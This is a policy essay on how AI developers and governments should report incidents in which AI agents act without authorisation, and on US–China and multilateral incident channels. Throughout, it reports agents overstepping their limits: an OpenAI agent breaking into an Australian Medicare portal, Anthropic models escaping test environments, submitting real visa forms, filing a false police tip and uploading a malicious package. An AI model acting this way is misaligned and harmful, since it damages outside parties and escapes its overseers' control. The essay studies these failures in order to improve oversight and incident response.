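A directory could have shortened only those last nine days, a tenth of the total. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, so somebody was on duty when the email arrived. But OpenAI had written to a mailbox for tip-offs, which the security team checked once a day. The team missed the message on Thursday and found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it. Staff started checking the flaw after the weekend, on 14 September. If a directory had given OpenAI the centre's telephone number, they could probably have started on 10 September.

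The last four of the nine days are harder to blame on a wrong address. The Australian Signals Directorate knew by 15 September, but the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office did not hear until the 19th. A better rule for passing on information within the Australian government would have helped, as would a second message from OpenAI, sent to a national office at the same time as the first.

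OpenAI already had contacts in the Australian government. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that in December 2025 an OpenAI representative sent the department draft press releases for the next day's announcements and invited officials to phone with questions. The department was then setting up the AI Safety Institute, which was one of the offices that learned of the breach nine days late.

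OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later explained that nobody used these contacts because staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He added that communication inside the company could have been much better. A directory would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had also required its security team to use it.

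The wording of the email may have caused some delay too. OpenAI presented it as a report of a "security vulnerability", which is what an outside researcher would call a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. Further down, the company explained that its model had used the flaw to read internal files. An official sorting through a tip-off mailbox could easily take such a message for one more bug report. A clearer notice might have begun like this:

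> An AI agent we were testing broke into your statistics portal on 19 June. The flaw it used may still be open. We have seen no sign that it read patient records, but we are still checking. Please call our duty officer, who can give you the details now.

OpenAI could probably have sent something similar in mid-August. The breach turned out to be minor because the portal held no personal records, but any other intruder could have used the flaw while OpenAI investigated.

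No directory would have shortened the first 83 days, because nobody knew about the breach for most of that time, and OpenAI did not write during the last 29 days, when it did know.

### What OpenAI and the Australian review proposed

Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He said the company would also make sure that several parts of a government heard about an incident.

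The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) lists other changes. OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. It was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025 and would add monitoring while it trained new models. White also mentions a system for intervening at once when the company finds its agents can take unauthorised actions.

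The promise of immediate notice depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when somebody first suspects a break-in, the website's owner hears within a day or so, but if it starts when the company finishes investigating, the promise would allow the same 29 days again. A developer should therefore specify in writing which event starts the clock, such as the first log entry showing that an agent entered somebody else's system without permission.

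The reporting deadlines that the Australian review suggested would have made a moderate difference in this case. If OpenAI had written within 72 hours of recording the breach, senior officials would have known after 66 days instead of 92. If it had also reached the right people immediately, they would have known after 57 days. Nearly all of those 57 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach.

OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to find such cases sooner, according to Information Age, which reports that the company's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and runs on around 7,000 processors. By early October, OpenAI had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

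### Anthropic's October disclosures

Three days after the hearing, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its own models. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have submitted, and got around restrictions on public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

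In one case, according to Hoefer, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy did not load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 interacted with randomly selected websites. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a site that collected information about unsolved murders, writing that it might have information about a case and remembered seeing somebody who matched a description. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached an investigator.

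Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives the police department's account of what followed. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and stopped the automated test. It told the police on 7 October and met with them the next day. On 9 October the police issued a press release, and Anthropic published its report. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said that Anthropic had contacted it that day.

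Anthropic says it notified each agency and briefed the White House. In Philadelphia at least, the notice quickly reached people who could discuss it, which is better than what happened in Australia. But the company took nine days to send it. A big-city police department is one of the easiest organisations to contact, so the delay probably came from inside Anthropic. Police called the total delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

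The table puts these cases beside the three break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed in July.

| Incident | From the event to discovery | From discovery to notice | From notice to the right people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | 9 days |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 72 days | 9 days | A meeting the next day |
| Anthropic's July disclosures | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days | Two of three organisations reached within 3 days |

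Discovery took the longest in every case. In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga says Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

Late discovery also makes the notice less useful, because a victim who hears about a break-in after 12 weeks may no longer have the logs to check the developer's account. The Mitiga executive advises possible victims to keep their own audit logs long enough to cover such delays, and to check an agent's account of what it did.

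### Why companies delay a notice

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A developer does have to confirm that the server was real, that it belonged to the organisation it plans to notify and that its own agent was responsible, but with good logs this should take a day or two. In Australia, the notice was still unclear after the extra weeks. Gallagher, the minister for government services, said that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

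Legal risk is a more serious obstacle. Albanese said that the inquiry into the Medicare breach would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and a candid notice may be used as evidence in a case. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that the American guidance on AI agent incidents does not address legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. They advise companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate.

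That advice makes sense for an analysis of who made which mistake, but it is a poor reason to withhold the facts a victim needs, such as when the agent got in, which flaw it used and what it copied. A company can send those facts in a short notice and address fault later. The notice may still hurt the company in court, but knowing about an open flaw in a health agency's website and saying nothing would be hard to defend.

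Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI was trying to build a relationship with the Australian government when its agent broke into the portal. Anthropic filed papers for a stock market listing in late October, and investors pay attention to news of such incidents. There is no public evidence that either company delayed a notice for commercial reasons, but anyone deciding whether to send one would know about these interests.

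Secrecy can protect the victim. If a developer announced a flaw before the website's owner had fixed it, other intruders could exploit it. This risk justifies a delay in publishing but not in telling the owner, who needs the information to fix the flaw.

The work of notifying many victims is a weaker excuse. Even if each notice took ten hours of staff time, 100 notices would take 1,000 hours, or about a month's work for six people. OpenAI's review probably costs more each day than all those notices would.

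The hardest problem is that a company might avoid detection by not reporting a breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. Albanese's public criticism gives developers a reason to write sooner next time, but a less scrupulous company could conclude that it should not write at all. A fair policy would punish concealment much more heavily than a mistake that the company promptly reports. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, and on 9 October American officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. Neither mandatory reporting nor the American requirement will achieve much if nobody can check whether a company has concealed a breach.

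### An inbound contact

Victims sometimes notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July, and they need a way to reach the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both have public channels for security researchers to report flaws in the companies' products. A hospital that finds an unknown agent in its appointment system has a different problem, and its report could wait behind hundreds of bug reports or go to someone who replies that the product is working as intended.

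A developer should therefore have a separate contact for people whose systems or safety one of its models may be affecting. The page should be easy to find in an ordinary web search, and the developer can put the same details in its security.txt file. It should include a telephone number and should not require the caller to have an account with the company. It also helps to list what the caller should have ready:

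- the network addresses the agent used
- the times of its actions, with the time zone
- any names, messages or files it left behind
- whether it is still active.

A victim who has only one of these should still call. Foreign governments need the same number and a way to prove who they are. The call-back procedure described earlier would work for them.

In the Medicare case, Services Australia had a mailbox, a security team and a centre staffed all night, but the message waited a day and a half because the centre's staff were not watching the mailbox. A developer with a busy support desk could easily make the same mistake. Its duty officer should receive every message to the emergency address directly, even if many turn out to be complaints about chatbots.

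### An outbound list for each country

A developer cannot list the victims of an incident in advance. For example, one of the websites chosen at random in Anthropic's test belonged to a police force. But a developer can list, for each country, the offices that could find the right person at almost any organisation there. The first entry should be the national CSIRT, followed by the national AI authority and, where possible, an office that can alert senior officials.

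Such a list might have the following entries for Australia and the United States.

| Purpose | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a victim and get a flaw fixed | Australian Signals Directorate | CISA |
| Explain what the agent did | AI Safety Institute | CAISSI and the National Security Agency's centre |
| Alert senior officials | National Cyber Security Coordinator | Super Intelligence Force |

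The developer should contact the victim and the first office on the list at the same time, so that a mistake with one address does not delay both reports. It should tell the other two offices within a day in a case like the Medicare breach, and could send them routine cases in a weekly summary.

Each entry needs a note on what the office does. CAISSI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described itself in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), under its earlier name CAISI, as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing, joint research and best practice. A developer could work with the centre's staff every week and still have no number to call about an incident outside office hours.

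Maintaining entries for nearly 200 countries is a lot of work for one company, so it could start with the 30 or so where it has the most customers or where its agents visit the most websites, and use FIRST's public list of response teams for the others. Several developers could share the work, since they all need the same contacts. The company's government relations staff should add the officials they know, because in OpenAI's case those names existed but the security team did not use them.

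The list should include companies too. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package that Anthropic's model had uploaded. If they had missed it, a quick call from Anthropic to PyPI would have protected more people than letters to each victim. Cloud providers and hosting companies belong on the list for the same reason.

AI developers also need contacts at the firms that build and run their tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four of the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed by September happened in tests built by one partner, Irregular. Anthropic identified the first three on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the victims the following Monday. That is reasonably fast, but a weekend could matter if a testing firm is running the same faulty setup for another customer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response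 and Security Gaps* says that a workshop of more than 400 participants found a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. A contract could give each side the other's on-call number and require a call within a few hours.

### A duty officer who can stop a model

The agent's activity had already ended when OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. In a live incident, the most useful thing a developer can do is halt the agent, so the person who answers the developer's phone needs the authority to do that or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

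How much authority the duty officer should have depends on what they would be stopping. A developer loses some time and computing power when it pauses an internal test. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs that its models might have reached the internet and before it had confirmed any break-in. Suspending one customer's account could interrupt a legitimate business, so the duty officer should first look at the account's recent activity. Restricting a model that millions of people use could itself do serious harm, for example if hospitals rely on it, so it should need a second person's agreement.

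| Action | Who can decide | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an internal test | The duty officer alone | A plausible report |
| Suspend a customer's agent for a few hours | The duty officer alone | A match between the report and the company's logs |
| Restrict a public model | The duty officer and a senior manager on call | Confirmed harm, or a strong sign of severe danger |

If developers pause tests readily, some pauses will be needless, including a few caused by pranksters or rivals. Developers can tolerate these because they can restart a test the next morning. OpenAI's choice not to pause a test in June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, is a reason to accept some needless pauses.

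Stopping the agent must not destroy evidence, so the duty officer should save the logs first or use a shutdown method that preserves them. Because AI models can behave differently each time, investigators may not be able to reproduce what happened.

### Who signs the notice

The Medicare case suggests that a company should not leave sending the first notice to whichever team finds the problem. Engineers may write to other engineers and forget the government. Lawyers may prefer to wait, and government relations staff may not understand the logs.

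Under one workable rule, the manager in charge of the incident would send the first notice within 24 hours of finding credible evidence. Lawyers would approve a template in advance. They could comment on each notice for a fixed period, perhaps four hours, after which the manager could send it without waiting for them. The manager would give a copy to the government relations team, which would phone the national contact to make sure somebody had read it.

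In the first notice, the company only needs to give a few facts, and it should be honest about what it does not know yet. A second notice, a few days later, can include a timeline and the relevant parts of the agent's logs. Lawyers and executives would have more say in the second notice because it takes more judgment to write.

The notice should also state when the company intends to publish. According to Information Age, the tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A week's warning would have made it easier to prepare, but a government should not be able to postpone publication indefinitely to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic did not name outside organisations in its October report, partly because some had asked it not to, and the Philadelphia police then chose to identify themselves. Leaving that choice to the victim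 seems right in most cases, except when members of the public need to protect themselves, for example by changing a password.

In June 2025, OpenAI published rules for reporting flaws it finds in other organisations' software, with flexible timelines. Flexible timelines work for a flaw a researcher finds by reading code. But when OpenAI's own agent has used the flaw to break in, the software's owner has to look for damage as well as fix the flaw, and needs a deadline.

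### Regular tests

A developer can test its inbound contact by having somebody pose as a victim, such as a clinic administrator who speaks little English, has one network address and does not know what a log is. The test should measure how long it takes before the tester is talking to a person who can stop a model. To test the outbound list, staff could phone a few contacts each month and aim to reach every country on the list twice a year.

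Past cases are useful for exercises. The developer could give its security team the facts OpenAI had on 12 August, without naming OpenAI, and ask them to write the notice and say whom they would send it to. If nobody thinks of the national CSIRT, the developer has found the problem before a real incident.

In June 2024, a joint government and industry exercise brought more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies to a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. Participants examined how they would share information about an incident and where their response plans were weak. The exercise concentrated on threats to AI systems and connected systems. An exercise today should include a foreign victim that has no relationship with the developer. NIST is considering exercises as part of its new work on AI incidents. Participants in its workshop wanted clearer responsibilities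 across vendors and other partners, MeriTalk reports.

### How the October practices compare

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published on 16 October cover much of this. They include preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The table compares them with the five needs above, using the National Law Review's summary of the practices.

| Need | What the practices include | What a developer should add |
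|---|---|---|
| Inbound contact | Channels for incoming reports | A telephone number that a victim can easily find |
| Outbound list | Notice to everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and reports to American agencies | Contacts in other countries |
| Duty officer | Automatic shutdown of affected agents and a pause for similar ones | A person with authority to act when the automatic system does not |
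| Signing rules | Sharing timelines and transcripts with victims' technical staff | A named sender and a deadline |
| Regular tests | Drills and independent auditors | Calls to contacts abroad |

Some of the practices go beyond the five needs. Developers should notify third parties whose systems an agent passed through, even if they were not its final target. This would include the security company that downloaded the PyPI package in Anthropic's case. The agencies also recommend investigating similar agents for the same failure, which might reveal other victims early. Before restarting, a developer should replay the incident to see whether its improved controls would have caught it. The Vanguard USA adds that senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a test resumes, and that developers should share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

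The Mitiga executive complains in TechRadar that the practices are for companies that train and test agents and do little for those affected by the agents' actions. By this count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half of them reached an outside party. The complaint is fair, although the executive has an interest in making it because Mitiga sells security services to possible victims. A company whose website an agent has entered would learn from the practices what it might hope to receive from the developer, but little about whom to call.

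The agencies' narrow definition of a control incident could also cause problems, because a hospital needs the same warning even if the agent was following instructions planted by an attacker. Developers should therefore decide whether to notify a victim based on what the agent did to the victim's systems, and use the definition only to sort reports for the American agencies.

The practices are voluntary, but the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That would give developers a legal reason to send notices, which might partly offset the legal reasons to delay them.

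### Warning other developers

Since discovery takes the longest, a warning from one developer to another may save more time than a better list of government contacts. Anthropic found its first three break-ins within three days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own wider review. Both companies had the evidence in their logs for weeks or months before they had a reason to look for it.

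The developers already have an organisation that could pass on such warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on the safety of the most advanced models, and other companies have joined since. Slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the May workshop, say that the Forum has had a mandate from the start to establish trusted and secure channels for sharing information. The slides list three subjects:

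- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons.

An agent that escapes its test environment does not fit neatly into any of these. Its hacking ability might count as a dangerous capability, but other developers most need to know how the environment failed. Adding containment failures and near misses as a fourth subject would fix this. A useful warning could be short and need not name the victim or describe the model. For example, it could say that agents had reached the internet through a particular kind of software server and that other developers should check theirs.

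A developer may still hesitate to warn others about an unreleased model, because competitors would learn something about what the model can do. The Forum could reduce this concern by passing on warnings without the sender's name, but so few companies can build such models that the others would often guess who sent them.

The Forum does not take part in mandatory incident reporting, and the slides warn against designing information-sharing that accidentally triggers a legal duty to report. The warning is understandable, because engineers will be slow to mention a near miss to another company if every mention has to go through the legal department. But a developer could also tell the Forum instead of the victim because it is more comfortable. Members could prevent this by agreeing that anyone who shares an incident whose victim is outside the Forum must confirm that the victim has been told,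 or say when it will be.

The slides also caution against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. This can be reconciled with Kwon's conclusion that partial information is better than none if the warning to victims and the report to regulators are separate documents. A victim with an open flaw should hear about it the same day, but a regulator that wants to know why the controls failed should allow a few weeks for the answer.

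The Forum could also help victims who do not know whose agent they are dealing with. In July, Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had attacked it but not which company's. If the Forum had a shared contact address for such cases, a victim could send the intruder's network addresses and times once, and every member would search its logs and answer yes or no within a few hours. Each company would have to trust the others to search honestly. The search would also miss attackers using freely downloadable models or models from developers outside the Forum, so a victim who received only negative answers would still need to ask a government for help.

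## New and proposed international channels for AI incidents

No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so an American hospital with a Chinese company's AI agent in its systems would probably need help from the Chinese government. A Chinese hospital with an American company's agent would likewise probably need help from the US government. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

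### The US–China channel

After meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The next day, Bessent called it an "incident line" and said the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

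The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) formally announced the agreement on 25 September, at the end of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry described the agreement in similar terms, but used "AI" where the American text has "super intelligence". The White House uses the two terms for the same technology, but someone reading its text narrowly could argue that a deepfake made with an ordinary model isn't a "super intelligence" incident.

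Bessent described the channel again in a speech on 10 November, as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), each government would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. That suits a developer that has found a break-in in its logs, but it doesn't clearly cover a victim's government that wants to ask, "Is this agent yours?" The channel should allow that question, because the Hugging Face breach began with it.

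VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the channel was operating. A week later, according to EconoTimes, there was still no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

Specialists have suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely one is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Between July and October 2026, developers disclosed about 15 cases, roughly one a week, in which an agent's unauthorised actions reached an outside party. Many of these could have met Triolo's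 trigger if the victims had been in the other country, but neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Medicare one would have met Chan's.

The broader trigger seems better for the channel's first year. Two governments can manage a weekly message, and it would give the staff at each end some practice before a serious case. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the channel also needs a fast route to them.

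Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. So far the lead officials on both sides, Bessent and He, are economic officials. They may be well placed to negotiate the channel, but neither of their offices is an obvious place to send an AI agent's logs during an overnight incident.

Neither government has published a reply time. The UN's 48-hour reply time would be too long for a break-in still in progress. An acknowledgement within an hour and a first answer within a day would be a reasonable start, since the receiving side usually has to ask a company before it can say much.

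Companies would have to supply most of the facts. Triolo says both governments first need domestic rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for notifying each other. Under present rules, if an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese power company, the company would have an hour to report a fairly serious incident to the authorities. The American developer has no federal reporting deadline and might not have noticed what its agent had done. Chinese officials could ask about the incident before American officials had heard of it. The American duty officer would need a way to reach every large developer that night, and permission to say "we don't know yet".

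Some incidents will be hard to discuss. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China rejected the charge as groundless. If somebody stole a model's weights and Washington suspected a Chinese company, a call through the channel might reveal to the thief what investigators knew. Even an accident report can reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

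### What came out of November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi's remarks, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), were more general. He wanted the countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Neither account includes a trigger or a reply time for the incident channel.

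Officials had planned a separate round of talks for such details. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gives the date of the talks as 27 November and says the two sides were preparing them within their trade consultations. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese state media commentary account, had already described the agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people close to the Chinese negotiators. It said the governments needed to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. It also called for a wider discussion among more countries.

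The last item on reporting is ambitious because neither government is likely to accept a penalty for a late message, though they might agree to explain any delay. Yuyuan Tantian also mentions a California state senator's idea that the state could try out cooperation first and build trust for a national arrangement. California receives incident reports, but under its present law it might have few to pass on.

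Before the round, Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Guo said Chinese officials could see a fight inside the American government and didn't know whom they could talk to (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). A named contact could solve part of this problem.

The talks may also expand to other topics. Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news organisation Caixin in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that they should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent likewise expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. These subjects are useful, but agreeing on them will take much longer than agreeing on a phone number. Until both governments name a staffed office and run a successful test, other countries should treat the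 channel as planned but not yet operating.

Its connection to trade is a risk. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, officials who meet about AI under the same arrangements may stop meeting, even if nobody has a complaint about AI.

### The record of US–China crisis lines

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) reports that the two countries have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a direct telephone link between their militaries since 2008. They have not always been able to reach each other when relations were bad.

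| Episode | What happened to communication |
|---|---|
| 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | American officials cannot reach their Chinese counterparts |
| 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | American diplomats struggle for hours to reach anyone with authority |
| 2020: Chinese officers fear an American attack before the US election | The top American general reportedly reassures a Chinese counterpart over the military link |
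| 2022: Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels several military talks |
| 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China declines a call between defence ministers |

One of the five cases in the table is a clear success. This probably understates the lines' value, because governments keep most crisis communications secret and a crisis that a call prevented may never become public. The success came in 2020, when the American side was offering reassurance and the Chinese general had nothing to lose by taking the call. In the other cases, China had a public grievance or stood accused itself, and silence was a way to show anger or gain time.

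In 1999, the U.S. government said its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was an accident caused by a bad map, and many people in China did not believe it. A government whose AI agent had just broken into a foreign power grid would also be claiming an accident, and would need logs to support that claim.

The 2022 case is the best test of an AI channel because the dispute was unrelated to the subjects of the talks that China stopped. On 5 August, three days after Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on civilian matters including drugs and climate change. China did not formally abolish the leaders' hotline or the military telephone link, but American officials said that senior Chinese officers weren't returning calls.

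Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication in November 2023. The countries' top officers spoke that December, about 16 months after the suspension, but the regional commanders did not speak until September 2024. At the pace of disclosures in late 2026, a 16-month gap would cover about 60 incidents in which an AI agent reached an outside party. Most would involve neither a Chinese victim nor a Chinese developer, but one serious case that did would be enough to make the lack of communication a problem.

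Like China, the United States has done this. In 2014 it suspended a joint commission with Russia over Crimea, which also stopped a working group on cyber issues. The communication lines the two countries had agreed on in 2013 fared better, since the countries still had channels for discussing ransomware in 2021. A line that technicians staff every day seems harder to suspend than a meeting, because someone has to deliberately order it stopped, whereas a meeting can lapse if nobody schedules it.

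Chinese strategists have also long made a more principled objection to crisis lines, arguing that they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China and so encourage more such operations. This objection applies less well to AI. An American developer is unlikely to test its agents more carelessly because two duty officers can call each other, and Chinese companies could have accidents too. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the mechanism doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities.

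An AI channel would have a better chance of surviving the next dispute if the agreement kept technical messages separate from trade and military talks. The two sides could state in advance that notices continue when other meetings stop. They could also send a weekly test message, so that both would notice a sudden silence and somebody would have to explain it. They could name a third country, such as Singapore, to pass messages on during the worst periods.

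China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They could use that channel for military AI incidents. If a software fault sends a drone off course, the matter belongs with officers who know where the other side's ships are, because an AI regulator would be of little use.

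### The Paris Call, the G7 and a "red phone"

A bilateral line doesn't help countries outside it, such as Australia or Kiribati, and it may not cover an incident that starts in a third country. Ruhl describes a scenario in which China learns that another state's AI system is acquiring resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and wants to work with Washington within minutes. If China and the United States each report only on their own models, neither would have to call the other about this incident.

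On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

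The promise on alerts therefore leaves each signer to decide what is serious and when to send an alert. Because it sets no deadline, OpenAI's 29-day wait before writing to Services Australia would be hard to call a breach. The mix of signers is more useful, because it includes six governments and two of the developers whose agents broke into outside systems in 2026. Those developers could warn a French ministry without waiting for the US government to pass the message on.

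The signers could quickly turn this into a working directory. It would need only 16 entries, one for each country and company, and would connect 120 pairs, half of which would match a government with a company. If each signer listed a telephone number and agreed to call within 24 hours of finding credible evidence of a break-in, the group would have something the UN directory lacks.

France's 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace also brought governments and companies together around voluntary principles. The United States did not join until 2021, under a different president. That is some reason to leave room for late signers, although China and Russia never joined the Paris Call.

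The G7 countries made commitments on sharing information at their 2026 summit in Evian, and Canada has called for a "red phone" for AI. A commitment to share is much easier to keep once each government has named the office that sends and receives the information. The group did something similar for computer crime in 1997, when its justice and interior ministers, then including Russia's, created a round-the-clock network of police contacts. Dozens of other countries joined later, and the Budapest Convention copied the idea.

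A red phone suggests a line between leaders, which would be right for an AI system that interferes with nuclear forces but excessive for most of the incidents of 2026. Leaders can't interpret technical evidence such as server logs, and a call at their level could make a stolen password look like the start of a war. Canada can already reach Washington and Paris easily, and the countries that are harder to reach are outside the G7.

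### Who could host a shared AI directory

A directory for many countries needs someone to maintain it. The candidates in the table differ mainly in whether they include China and whether they can list companies.

| Host | Who is in | Can it list companies? | How soon | Likely objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global POC Directory | 125 states, open to all 193 UN members | No | Now, for a state that lists its AI office as a contact. A separate AI field would need agreement | Some states will say that AI goes beyond ICT security, and others oppose a role for companies |
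| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, UK, EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China | Nothing obvious prevents it | Months | Institutes may not want an emergency role. China and most developing countries are outside |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries, including the US but not China | Probably, as it already collects reports from AI companies | About a year | Non-members may see it as a rich countries' list |
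| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Serves all UN members | Possibly, with a new mandate | A year or more | The US opposes global governance of AI through the UN |
| New body | Whoever joins | Yes, if its founders agree | Years, unless a disaster speeds it up | Cost, and rivalry over who leads it |

The start times are estimates, because no host has yet agreed to take on the work.

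The Global POC Directory has by far the widest reach. Its main limit is that its rules are about ICT security. They clearly cover a break-in by a rogue AI agent, but probably not a chatbot that helps somebody make a biological weapon. States that worry about the UN's growing role could object if others used the directory for the chatbot case. Adding a company to the directory would reopen an argument that the cautious states have already won.

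The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Its staff know the models, and several of them work with the main developers. The ten members could quickly exchange phone numbers. But they have mainly worked together on methods for testing models, and in December 2025 they gave the network a new name that emphasizes measurement and evaluation. Most institutes don't have night staff. The American institute has no permanent leader, so its directory entry, the most important one, might be unreliable.

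The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, has done more than the others on reporting. It tracks AI incidents reported in the news and has published a common format for describing them. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sent it reports on their safety practices under a scheme that grew out of the G7. About 50 governments already keep an OECD contact point for complaints about multinational companies, which shows that the OECD can run a list of national offices. But these contacts handle disputes that last for months, and the OECD has no emergency desk.

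The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports the UN's talks on AI governance. It could in theory cover every country and talk to companies, but it has never run an emergency contact list, and the Global Mechanism might see a second UN directory as competition. American opposition is the bigger obstacle. In September 2025 a senior White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take control of AI. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA reports. A contact list isn't regulation, but it would look more like regulation if it were kept by an office that works on AI governance than if it were kept by the UN's disarmament office.

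A new body could choose its own members and rules, but governments would first have to agree on where to base it and who would fund it. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. American developers seem very unlikely to send their incident reports there.

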